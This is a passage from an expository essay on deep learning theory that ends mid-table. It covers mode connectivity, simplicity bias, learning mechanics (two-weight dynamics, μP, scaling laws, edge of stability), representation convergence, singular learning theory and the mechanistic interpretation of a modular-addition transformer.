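The eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the predictions change most. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that these directions can reveal the few weighted sums on which the answer depends. Refitting the kernel with distances stretched along these directions gives a kernel method that learns features.

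So the important contrast is between fixed and learned features, whichever kind of model has them. Networks are still unusually good at learning features from images, sound and text, and Wilson says it isn't entirely clear why. In some problems, only a few weighted sums of the inputs matter. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) distinguishes algorithms designed for such problems from general-purpose networks, which have to discover this structure on their own. According to *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025), networks can do so with close to the fewest examples any method would need. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) nevertheless calls a rigorous description of how networks adapt to such features "the holy grail of machine learning theory".

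### Paths between separately trained networks

Training the same network twice from different random starting weights usually produces very different final weights, and averaging them gives a useless network. Garipov, Izmailov, Wilson and colleagues (2018) measured the error along the straight line between the weights of two such networks in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. For one network design, the test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90% halfway along, the same as random guessing. It looked as if each training run ended in a separate region of low error, with high error in between.

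To find a way around, Garipov and colleagues then joined the two networks by two straight segments that met at a third point. They picked random positions along this route and used gradient descent to move the third point so that the loss at those positions fell. With this single bend, the training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the whole route. This is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a solution that training reaches.

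Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found such paths independently with a technique from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between the two trained ones and lowered the loss of each by moving it at right angles to the chain. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, the average test error was 4.9% at the ends and at most 5.1% along the path. For the smallest network, it rose from 21.4% to 23.6%. The barriers generally shrank as networks became wider and deeper. Draxler and colleagues concluded that the solutions are best seen as points on "a single connected manifold of low loss".

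They explain the paths by spare capacity. Suppose a tiny linear network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is the input itself. The settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 are both perfect, but no continuous path of perfect settings joins them, because a would have to pass through zero, where the output is always zero. If the network has a second unit, such a path exists.

| Step | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ | a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ |
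|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prepare the spare unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shift the output to the spare unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse the idle unit | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift the output back | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off the spare unit | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this toy example, the network computes the same function at every point as the weights move steadily from each row to the next. Networks along the paths between real networks, however, make different predictions. Garipov and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of one endpoint and a network 40% of the way along the path gave as low an error as averaging the predictions of both endpoints.

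Mode connectivity overturned the view that good solutions lie in isolated valleys of the loss. It also weakened, but didn't fully answer, the old objection that a nonconvex loss should trap gradient descent in a poor solution. A path between two good solutions doesn't explain how training reached either of them from a random start.

Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, say that the theoretical explanation for mode connectivity "remains unclear". One theorem they review guarantees that solutions are connected if the first hidden layer has more units than there are training examples. For CIFAR-10 this means more than 50,000 units, far more than practitioners use. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, built a small network for which two popular optimizers find perfect solutions with no path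 of perfect solutions between them. But they found low-loss paths even between GPT-2 models trained with different optimizers.

Other researchers have extended the finding. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many networks. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found that straight lines of low loss can join separately trained GPT-2 models, once their weights are rearranged in ways that don't change what the models compute.

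### One learner for many problems

Engineers used to build a different kind of model for each kind of data. They designed image features by hand, and later used convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for text. The transformer architecture has since replaced many of these models. In a transformer, each piece of the input, such as a word or a patch of an image, takes in information from the other pieces, weighted by values computed from the input.

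This would have surprised the statisticians Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat. In 1992 they argued from the bias-variance trade-off that designers would have to "hard-wire" important properties into a network, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak recalls in Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*. Wilson mentions a contrary result, that trained image transformers can respond more consistently to image shifts than convolutional networks, which have that symmetry built in but lose some of it through sampling errors.

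Large language models can also learn without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt gives four English words with their French translations and then a fifth English word, the model will usually continue with the French for the fifth. Wilson compares this to a Gaussian process, which also makes predictions from new data without changing its kernel. He suggests thinking of a trained transformer as a mixture of many Gaussian processes with different kernels, combined to suit the prompt. Language models trained on text can also forecast numerical series about as well as models built for forecasting. The comparison makes in-context learning less strange, but it doesn't explain how training a model to predict the next word produces such a mixture.

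In 1996 David Wolpert proved a well-known "no free lunch" theorem that seems to rule out general-purpose learners. It shows that on yes-or-no problems every learner is right half the time on unseen cases, averaged over all possible ways of labeling them. With three unseen cases, for example, there are eight possible labelings. Whatever a learner predicts for a case, four labelings agree and four disagree, so it averages 1.5 correct answers out of three. A learner that beats chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others. People often conclude from this that every problem needs a specially designed learner.

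That conclusion depends on giving equal weight to every labeling, and nearly all labelings are random lists that no program could shorten. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), which Wilson also co-wrote, argues that real data are much simpler than these lists, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks share the bias towards simplicity.

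In experiments, trained networks compressed the labels of image sets and tables, in most cases to far less than the length of the raw list. Tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays were also turned into images, with one pixel for each column, and used to train convolutional networks. These images contain no spatial pattern for the filters to use, but the networks still predicted well, and a compression bound accounted for nearly all of their performance.

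Goldblum and colleagues also generated number sequences from short formulas such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula grew longer. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training data, so the more telling test used untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. Even these models produced repetitive sequences much more often than chance would.

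Repeating a symbol is a very mild kind of simplicity, though, and far from recognising faces. A shared bias towards short descriptions explains how one learner can do well on many problems, but it doesn't determine which of the many simple functions a network will learn, or from how many examples. Goldblum and colleagues also note that a transformer can do only limited computation on each input, which rules out some short programs that take many steps. They add that letting it write out its reasoning only partly removes this limit.

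Their answer relies on ideas from the 1960s, so it doesn't support the New-concepts reading. Like the compression bounds, it doesn't explain why real data are compressible, so it also leaves open David Hume's question of why past patterns should continue.

### Fitting a model or teaching a skill

In a post on Windows on Theory, Barak objects to the whole statistical description of deep learning. He accepts that its equations and code look like model fitting, but argues that the process is radically different and resembles teaching a student mathematics. Practising calculus helps a student with other problems, and algebra exercises don't harm the student's calculus. Understanding sometimes arrives suddenly, and different textbooks can lead to much the same knowledge. In classical model fitting, by contrast, irrelevant features and mixed data sources make the task harder, returns diminish steadily,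 and the choice of loss matters a lot.

In the main example, a network first learns a representation of images without using labels, for instance by filling in missing parts. A simple linear classifier then learns to predict the labels from that representation. Barak regards the classifier as ordinary statistics and attributes the "magic" to the representation. Supervised networks seem to work similarly, since they learn similar representations. Barak agrees with Wilson that having more parameters than examples isn't what makes networks special, and points out that large language models typically have more data than parameters.

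Statisticians can reply that their subject is broader than this. In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) describe networks as "highly nonlinear statistical models" that can encode complicated representations of data. Barak partly concedes the point, explaining that the target is "classical" textbook statistics, which many statisticians now go beyond. Statistics has widened before. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman urged colleagues to take purely predictive algorithms seriously. Bradley Efron replied that this looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle", but later admitted that Breiman had been "more prescient than me".

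Some of Barak's contrasts also have statistical counterparts. Principal components regression, which is decades old, has the same two stages. It finds the main directions of variation in unlabelled inputs, then fits a linear model to them. Sudden gains can also come from gradual ones. If a problem takes ten steps and a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole problem jumps from 11% to 60%.

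The reply is weaker at explaining the learned representation. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin mainly analyse networks in a regime where training hardly changes the features, and they say that none of the results they review shows a benefit from depth. They can call a deep network a statistical model without being able to predict which features it will learn. The comparison with a student doesn't predict the features either, because it only describes resemblances and gives no quantity to calculate. Barak doesn't claim to have a theory, and strongly suspects that no complete one exists.

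### From distinctive to new

The inference from these traits to a new science has two premises:

1. Neural networks learn features and adapt to different kinds of data to a degree that no other method matches.
2. Existing concepts cannot explain what is distinctive about a method.

The first premise is about right, but the history of statistics contradicts the second. Random forests, which Breiman introduced in 2001, were distinctive. They average many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data with random restrictions on its choices. If each of B trees has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

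ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance of the forest's average prediction is about 11% of a single tree's variance. A textbook formula therefore explains much of the benefit of averaging. Forests even learn a measure of similarity, in which two inputs are alike if many trees put them in the same leaf.

Mathematicians showed that smoothing splines, which are flexible curves made of polynomial pieces, make the same predictions as a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. Until then, smoothing splines had also seemed to be a separate method.

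Statistics may also come to explain feature learning, and it has begun to in the simplest case, where an answer depends on a few weighted sums of the inputs. Statisticians studied this problem before the current interest in networks, and the 2026 theorem about kernels takes the term "central subspace" from them. Deep networks, however, build features out of other features over many layers, from photographs and text whose structure nobody knows how to write down. Existing theory offers no general way to calculate which features a given network will learn from a given data set.

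For now, this gap supports the Not-yet-explained reading. The case of deep networks would differ from that of forests and splines if someone found a quantity that predicts a network's features before training and that nobody could restate in terms of kernels, variance or compression.

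## The case for a mechanics of training

No existing theory can calculate in advance which features a network will learn, so Simon and colleagues propose to study how training produces them. They call their proposed theory learning mechanics because the gradient moves a network's weights much as forces move objects. Researchers can observe every step of training, but it is hard to understand because billions of weights change together.

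Nobody can track the more than 10²⁰ molecules in a lungful of air, yet a simple equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Simon and colleagues argue that training neural networks has simple regularities too, and they collect evidence from five kinds of research.

| Kind of research | Example from deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that theorists can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear steps | The hydrogen atom |
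| Limits in which a quantity becomes infinite or zero | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Boyle's law |
| Study of the settings that control training | Carrying a learning rate over to a larger network | The number that predicts turbulence in a pipe |
| Behaviour shared by different systems | Similar representations in different models | Magnets and fluids that behave alike near a critical point |

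Known laws and good measurements don't guarantee useful predictions. Meteorologists know the equations of air flow but can't forecast a particular day's weather a month ahead. The case for a mechanics of training therefore depends on whether the regularities cover what people want to know about networks.

### What the theory would have to do

Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from the basic description of training, makes quantitative statements and agrees with simple experiments. It should cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together. It should also be simple enough to give insight and useful to engineers, with a clear account of where it stops working.

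Proponents of a mechanics of training prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. The double descent calculation gives such a prediction. For 100 examples with 50 independent Gaussian features, it puts the average error due to label noise at 1.02σ². An experimenter who repeatedly measured 0.5σ² or 2σ² would refute it. Both measurements would be consistent with a proof that the error is at most 10σ², so neither would show whether the theorist who proved it understood the method.

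The sharper statement assumes that the features are Gaussian, and it may fail for other data. Simon and colleagues accept such limits as long as their theory works for realistic networks. They expect it to break down for many small or specially constructed ones.

### A network with two weights

A deep linear network has no nonlinear steps. Its layers together compute a single linear function, so depth adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes how the network learns.

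The smallest example is f(x) = abx, with one weight in each of two layers. Suppose the right answer is sx, where s is the strength of the pattern, and the inputs have variance 1. The loss is then ½(s − ab)². Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight. The quantity a² − b² never changes, because the two rates contribute equal amounts to a² and b², so weights that start equal stay equal. Writing u for the product ab, we get

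du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population with a limited food supply. Growth is slow at first because u is small, speeds up until u reaches s/2, and slows down again as u approaches s. If u starts at u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)]

and u reaches half of s at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). Starting from u₀ = 0.001, this takes 3.5 units of time for a pattern of strength 1 and 11 for a pattern of strength 0.25. A network with a single weight w, starting from zero, follows dw/dt = s − w and gets halfway at time 0.69 whatever the strength.

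| Time | Strength 1, two weights | Strength 0.25, two weights | Either strength, one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% learned | 1% | 86% |
| 3.5 | 52% | 2% | 97% |
| 5 | 96% | 5% | 99% |
| 11 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 92% | 100% |

Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger deep linear networks can learn in the same way. With suitable inputs and starting weights, a separate equation describes how the network learns each pattern linking inputs to outputs. The network therefore learns the patterns in steps, starting with the strongest. Simon and colleagues report similar behaviour in ordinary nonlinear networks, which often learn simpler functions before complex ones.

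If training stops at time 5, the two-layer network has learned the strong pattern and very little of the weak one. This helps if the weak pattern is an accident of the training data, and hurts if it is real. The network favors strong patterns because it multiplies one weight by another. Its loss contains no penalty on weak patterns, whereas Wilson added a penalty on the high powers of a polynomial.

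Simon and colleagues find this type of explanation missing from accounts based on statistics or compression, which identify a simplicity bias but don't explain how training produces it. Nobody has found the general measure of simplicity that networks minimise, if there is one. Candidates include program length, circuit size and the size of the weights.

The two-weight network is only a partial answer to this question. If training continues, it learns both patterns completely, so the order in which it learns them can't by itself explain why networks trained to zero error generalize. The order affects the final result when many solutions fit the data and training reaches a simple one first. That seems to happen when a product of matrices is trained to reconstruct a table from a few measurements, the problem in which Alexander and colleagues found gradient descent necessary.

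### Large starting weights and very wide networks

The step-by-step learning depends on small starting weights. In the example, each weight begins at about 0.03 and grows to 1. Suppose instead that both weights begin at 10, and we subtract the starting output of 100x so that the network's output still begins at zero. To learn the pattern of strength 1, each weight then only has to grow to 10.05. The learning speed depends on a² + b², which stays close to 200, so the network learns strong and weak patterns equally fast.

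Theorists call training with tiny relative changes "lazy" and training with large ones "rich". A lazy network behaves like a kernel method. Its features stay practically fixed, and its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, depends on the architecture and the starting weights. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can accurately predict a lazy network's test error, but the predictions are often too pessimistic for ordinary networks, which learn features.

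The same choice arises in very wide networks. Suppose a network adds up the contributions of 10,000 units and multiplies the total by 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its output rises by 1 if each unit's contribution rises by 0.01. If the multiplier is 1/10,000, each contribution has to rise by 1, which is a large change. As the width goes to infinity, the features stay fixed during training with the first multiplier and continue to change with the second. For a few years, many theorists studied the limit with fixed features. They had to scale the weights differently to show that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

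In Imbue's *learning mechanics*, a 2026 interview with Simon and Kunin, Kunin calls the study of limits perhaps the most important of the five kinds of research, because it has given the most precise statements about realistic systems. The paper proposes that practical networks are approximations to infinite ones, much as an engineer's mesh of small elements approximates a steel beam. This would explain why larger networks tend to work better. Simon and colleagues say the idea would be refuted by proof that finite size brings a general benefit that can't be achieved any other way.

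### Carrying a learning rate to a larger network

The clearest practical result from the study of infinitely wide networks concerns the learning rate, the step size η in gradient descent. A rate that works well for a small network often fails for a wide one, and trying many rates on a large model takes too much compute. In the interview, Simon compares this problem to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if engineers know how stresses change with size.

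A wider network can need a smaller learning rate. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs of size about 1, each multiplied by a weight. When the weights are random, positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n, so starting weights of size 1/√n keep it steady. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. If the optimizer moves every weight by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 1 when n = 100 and by 100 when n = 10,000. Keeping the rise at 1 in the wider network requires cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100, so that each weight moves by 0.0001.

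Greg Yang and colleagues worked out such rules for all the layers of a network, in a scheme called maximal update parameterization, or μP. It writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

where theory supplies the exponent c and engineers find η₀ by experiment. Yang and colleagues tested the scheme on transformers trained on Wikipedia text. With standard settings, the best learning rate fell as the networks grew wider. With μP it stayed nearly constant, so engineers could tune a narrow network and use the result for a wide one.

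The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It describes the limit of infinite width, but μP is useful only if the best learning rate settles at widths that people can train in practice. Simon and colleagues cite early evidence that a few properties of the weight matrices settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best rate.

### Laws found by measurement

The best-known laws of deep learning are the neural scaling laws. Within a family of similar networks, the test loss falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the computing power used. For size N, the relation has the form

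loss ∝ N^(−α)

If α were 0.1, a network ten times as large would have 79% of the loss, and halving the loss would take a network about a thousand times as large. Companies rely on such curves to decide how large a model to train. Nobody can yet explain why the curves are power laws or calculate α in advance for realistic data and networks.

One candidate explanation is that networks learn in steps. Suppose a task consists of very many patterns, and learning the k-th most useful one lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−1.1). After a network learns the N most useful patterns, its remaining loss is proportional to N^(−0.1). Many small steps would then add up to a smooth curve. But the 1.1 has to come from the data, not from the theory of training. Other explanations are based on the number of dimensions in which the data vary, and the architecture and optimizer may also affect the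 exponent.

The edge of stability is a less famous law with a better explanation. On a curved loss ½λx², each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so x shrinks only if the curvature λ is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, that threshold is 20. At a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, so x changes sign at each step but moves closer to the minimum. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than a hundred times as far from the minimum as when it started.

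In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using the whole data set at every step. They measured the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then hovered at or just above that value. They found the same pattern with different learning rates.

Training at the edge should diverge according to the simple calculation, but later work explained why it doesn't. In a real network the curvature varies from place to place, and jumping back and forth across a steep valley pushes the weights towards a wider part of the valley. The sharpness then falls below the threshold, the jumping dies down, and the sharpness starts to rise again. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues predicted the path of the weights in realistic networks by adding a penalty on curvature to gradient flow, and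 the predictions closely matched their experiments.

The edge of stability has a less clear connection to generalization. The two-weight network fits a pattern of strength 1 perfectly whenever ab = 1, and the sharpness at such a solution is a² + b². This is 2 for a = b = 1 and about 16 for a = 4, b = 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.5, the threshold is 4, so gradient descent can settle at the first solution but not at the second. Yet both solutions compute the same function. Low sharpness therefore can't explain good generalization unless it goes with a difference in the function, and Simon and colleagues list the connection as an open problem. They also lack a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

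### Whether different models learn the same representations

A theory of one network would be of little use if other networks behaved quite differently. Some evidence suggests that different networks behave alike. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, produce nearly identical images from the same noise even when their architectures differ. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared how language models represent captions with how vision models represent the matching images. They reported that the two become more similar as the language models improve. In what they call the "Platonic representation hypothesis", they propose that capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world.

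Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this similarity comes from how researchers measure it. A common score, centred kernel alignment, rises with the number of features even when two representations are unrelated. For random features measured on 1,000 inputs, it averages about 0.09 with 100 features and about 0.5 with 1,000 features. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. There are 144 pairs between two 12-layer models and 2,304 between two 48-layer models, so larger models have more chances of a high score.

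To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the best score each time. They then counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffled data could produce. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for scores that compare whole representations. Models still agreed about which inputs are nearest neighbours, but not about the distances between them. Chance has little effect on the neighbour score, because two unrelated representations of 1,000 inputs share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours, whatever the number of features.

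Gröger and colleagues concluded that convergence is local. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while the other scores are global and depend on them. They therefore built a global score that ignores distances. For each model, they joined all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, then counted the links the two models shared. After the same correction, this score also rose with the models' capacity.

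When You and colleagues required distances to agree too, similarity fell and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. The size of this effect depends on how closely distances have to agree. Their formula gives a shared link a weight of

exp(−|difference between the logarithms of the two distances| / τ)

A 10% difference in distance gives a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, but less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01, the setting they call moderate. The score at that setting can therefore be low even when the distances are roughly alike.

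These results suggest that models increasingly agree about which things are related, but agree much less about the exact distances between them. This limits what a general theory could predict, because a calculation of one network's neighbour relations might apply to other networks, but a calculation of its exact distances probably wouldn't.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, offers another explanation for the preference for simple functions, based on how much of the weight space gives nearly the same function. Suppose we draw the two weights a and b at random between −1 and 1. About 5.6% of the draws put ab within 0.01 of 0, and only 1.4% put it within 0.01 of 0.25. So before any training, weights that give almost no pattern are about four times as common as weights that give a pattern of strength close to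 0.25.

The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how fast this room shrinks as we require a closer fit. For the pattern of strength 0.25, a tolerance ten times tighter leaves a tenth of the room, but it would leave only a hundredth if both weights had to take particular values. The two weights count as one here because a change in a can offset a change in b. In Bayesian learning, which starts from a prior over all the weights and updates it on the data, the learning coefficient replaces the number of parameters as the measure of complexity.

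Simon and colleagues think this programme shares their goal but uses different tools. In comments under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Lawrence Chan credits the programme with new insights, including that older theory ignored the many directions in which weights can change without affecting the loss.

In April 2026, critics commenting on another of Chan's posts argued that the theory describes Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. They added that it shows that networks strongly favour some functions, but not why those functions are good. A defender granted that the theory doesn't yet explain why networks trained by gradient descent generalize, but expected the amount of room to strongly influence where gradient descent goes.

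Peleg and Hein's experiments bear on this question because guess and check finds functions in proportion to how much of the weight space they occupy. In their small networks, it did much worse than gradient descent with normal starting weights, but nobody knows how large the gap is in a full-sized network.

Another critic objected that the theory's formulas hold when there are very many examples, whereas the puzzle concerns networks with more parameters than examples. The defender answered that such approximations often work well for moderate amounts of data, and that only experiments can show when they fail. The critic thought theorists could also settle the matter by calculating whether the neglected terms are small.

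### Doubts about usefulness and breadth

In *Quick paper review*, Chan finds the case for some theory of training stronger than the case for a useful or broad one. In Chan's view, theorists have mostly explained phenomena that experimenters already knew about, and μP is the one notable practical result. Chan thinks engineers could have found even μP's rules by experiment or from a simple model, and reports hearing from engineers that such academic theory hadn't helped them with large language models. Simon says in the interview that AI developers used μP a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that its ideas are now part of how people scale up models. Neither Chan nor Simon gives figures, and both could be right if engineers use the rules without thinking of them as theory.

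Chan also objects to the scope of learning mechanics. It offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, so Chan doubts that it would amount to a theory of deep learning even if it succeeded. Simon and colleagues leave that task to interpretability research, which they hope to give firmer foundations. The disagreement is partly about their paper's title, since in the text they promise a theory of "important properties and statistics" and say outright that it shouldn't describe everything.

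A few days later, Chan published a partial change of mind, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement, but learned from further reading that Yang had built on earlier studies of how signals pass through wide networks with random weights. Yang had also extended to deep networks a limit that others had worked out for two layers. This line of research was cumulative and had produced predictions that experiments confirmed. Chan now recommends it to mathematically minded newcomers.

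Chan hasn't changed position on the central claims, and still considers it far from established that a theory will explain why networks generalize, why particular architectures work, or which features a network learns. Chan also doesn't think the work on infinite width has resolved the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter. In the comments on the earlier post, Chan compares the field with physicists' knowledge of the sun before the Second World War, when they knew what it was made of and roughly how it produced energy. Deep learning theorists have scaling laws, which resemble the known relation between a star's mass and its brightness, but only a very rudimentary account of the mechanism.

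### A theory of data

Some people think theorists are studying the wrong thing. A commenter on Chan's review argued that the theory of learning is already sophisticated, and that its difficulty explaining large language models suggests the missing complexity is in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously closer to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to calculate this from the loss functions of the three tasks.

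Chan replied that the theory of 2016 was also sophisticated, and suited real networks even less well than today's theory does. Chan also asked why anyone should expect a theory of data to be useful in practice, and argued that the learner must matter too, since a rock can't generalize from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues think that a complete account needs both theories, and they include the study of data in their programme. They point to statistical regularities that many data sets share, such as the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages.

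The worked examples support the commenter more than Chan's reply suggests. The logistic equation gives the time at which a network learns each pattern, but only if the strengths of the patterns are known. The explanation of scaling laws likewise requires knowing how quickly the usefulness of patterns falls off. In both cases the theory of training derives facts about the network from facts about the data, and researchers lack those facts about the data for photographs and text.

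### Old tools and a new object

Mathematicians may want more rigour than learning mechanics promises. In his TIME essay *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Jacob Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology's foundations "in a precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced a move to OpenAI. In *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, Ben Cohen (2026) reported that Tsimerman wants to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to study AI, including how it makes decisions.

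Simon and colleagues also want precision but put less weight on proof. They advise newcomers to run experiments often and to value simple insights above technical complexity. Each approach has produced results that the other could not easily have reached. Researchers found the edge of stability by measurement, and a theorist relying on the textbook calculation would have expected training to fail there. Nagarajan and Kolter needed a proof to show that no refinement of uniform convergence could work in their example, because no finite number of experiments could have ruled out every refinement.

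Most of the tools of learning mechanics are old. The logistic equation dates from the nineteenth century, and the threshold of 2/η comes from classical optimization theory. Physicists have long replaced the interactions of many particles with an average. The quantity a² − b² stays constant because of a symmetry, since doubling a and halving b leaves the network's output unchanged. Physicists derive conservation laws from such symmetries with a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918.

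A field can be a new science without new basic laws. Fluid dynamics follows from Newton's laws, but engineers still needed the Reynolds number, which combines a fluid's speed, density and viscosity with the width of the pipe. They use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent without a full calculation. Theorists can similarly use the distinction between lazy and rich training to predict whether a network will learn features before working out which ones. In this sense, learning mechanics already looks like a new branch of applied physics and statistics, with its own objects of study and some confirmed predictions.

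The New-concepts reading of "mysterious" needs more than that, because it is the claim that existing concepts cannot explain deep learning. So far, existing concepts have been enough for every explanation that learning mechanics can offer. The distinction between lazy and rich training was a discovery, but ordinary calculus is enough to describe it in the two-weight network. The open questions about scaling exponents and learned features fit the Not-yet-explained reading. If a new concept is needed, it is more likely to concern the data than the training rule, because researchers know the rule exactly and have no comparable description of photographs or text. A good test of such a concept would be whether researchers could use it to predict a scaling exponent from a data set before training any network on it.

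## Finding the mechanism inside a trained network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a particular network does its task, such as telling a cat from a dog. A theory that could predict a scaling exponent from the data would not explain this. The researchers look for the network's features and for its circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a recognisable step of the task. In a mechanistic explanation, they describe what each part represents and how the parts combine to produce the output.

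Researchers can test a claim that a language model uses a certain group of units to choose between "is" and "are" by changing the values of those units. If the claim is right, setting them to zero, called ablation, should disrupt the choice and leave other abilities intact. Forcing them into their plural state after a singular noun should make the model write "are". Observing that the units are active after plural nouns is much weaker evidence, because later layers might ignore them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervened on neurons and found that about a hundred are enough to control subject-verb agreement.

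A convincing explanation can still be an artifact of the method. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found an apparently significant response, because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The paper calls for researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do.

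### A network that adds on a circle

The clearest success so far concerns a very small transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and wrap around at 113, as a clock wraps around at 12. (Chan is the same Lawrence Chan who later doubted the usefulness of learning mechanics.) For example, 60 + 70 = 130 becomes 17. The network has one attention layer and 512 hidden units, and it scores each of the 113 possible answers. It learned to do the addition using circles and trigonometry, without being given either.

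1. The network turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency. Raising a by 1 moves the point k/113 of a turn, so 113 steps bring it back to where it started.

2. The attention layer and the hidden units combine the two points by a textbook identity, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a matching one for the sine. The result is the point for a + b, already wrapped around.

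3. For each possible answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this step needs only a weighted sum.

4. The network repeats all this for several frequencies and adds the results.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero, which happens when c is the right answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, because some wrong answers also score close to 1. The network Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, the scores for 60 + 70 are as follows.

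| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

At frequency 14, the answer 25 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, 17, but frequency 35 rules it out. The five waves peak together only at the right answer. Of the 112 wrong answers, 33 and 1 come closest, with about half its score. The real network weights the frequencies a little differently and scales up the scores before turning them into probabilities. On sums it never saw in training, it typically gives the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998.

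Nanda and colleagues first noticed the waves in the weights and activity, then checked that the network depends on them. A degree-two formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency described 433 of the 512 hidden units well. The last layer uses almost nothing from the hidden units except ten weighted sums, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. The researchers then changed the network and measured its loss.

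| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
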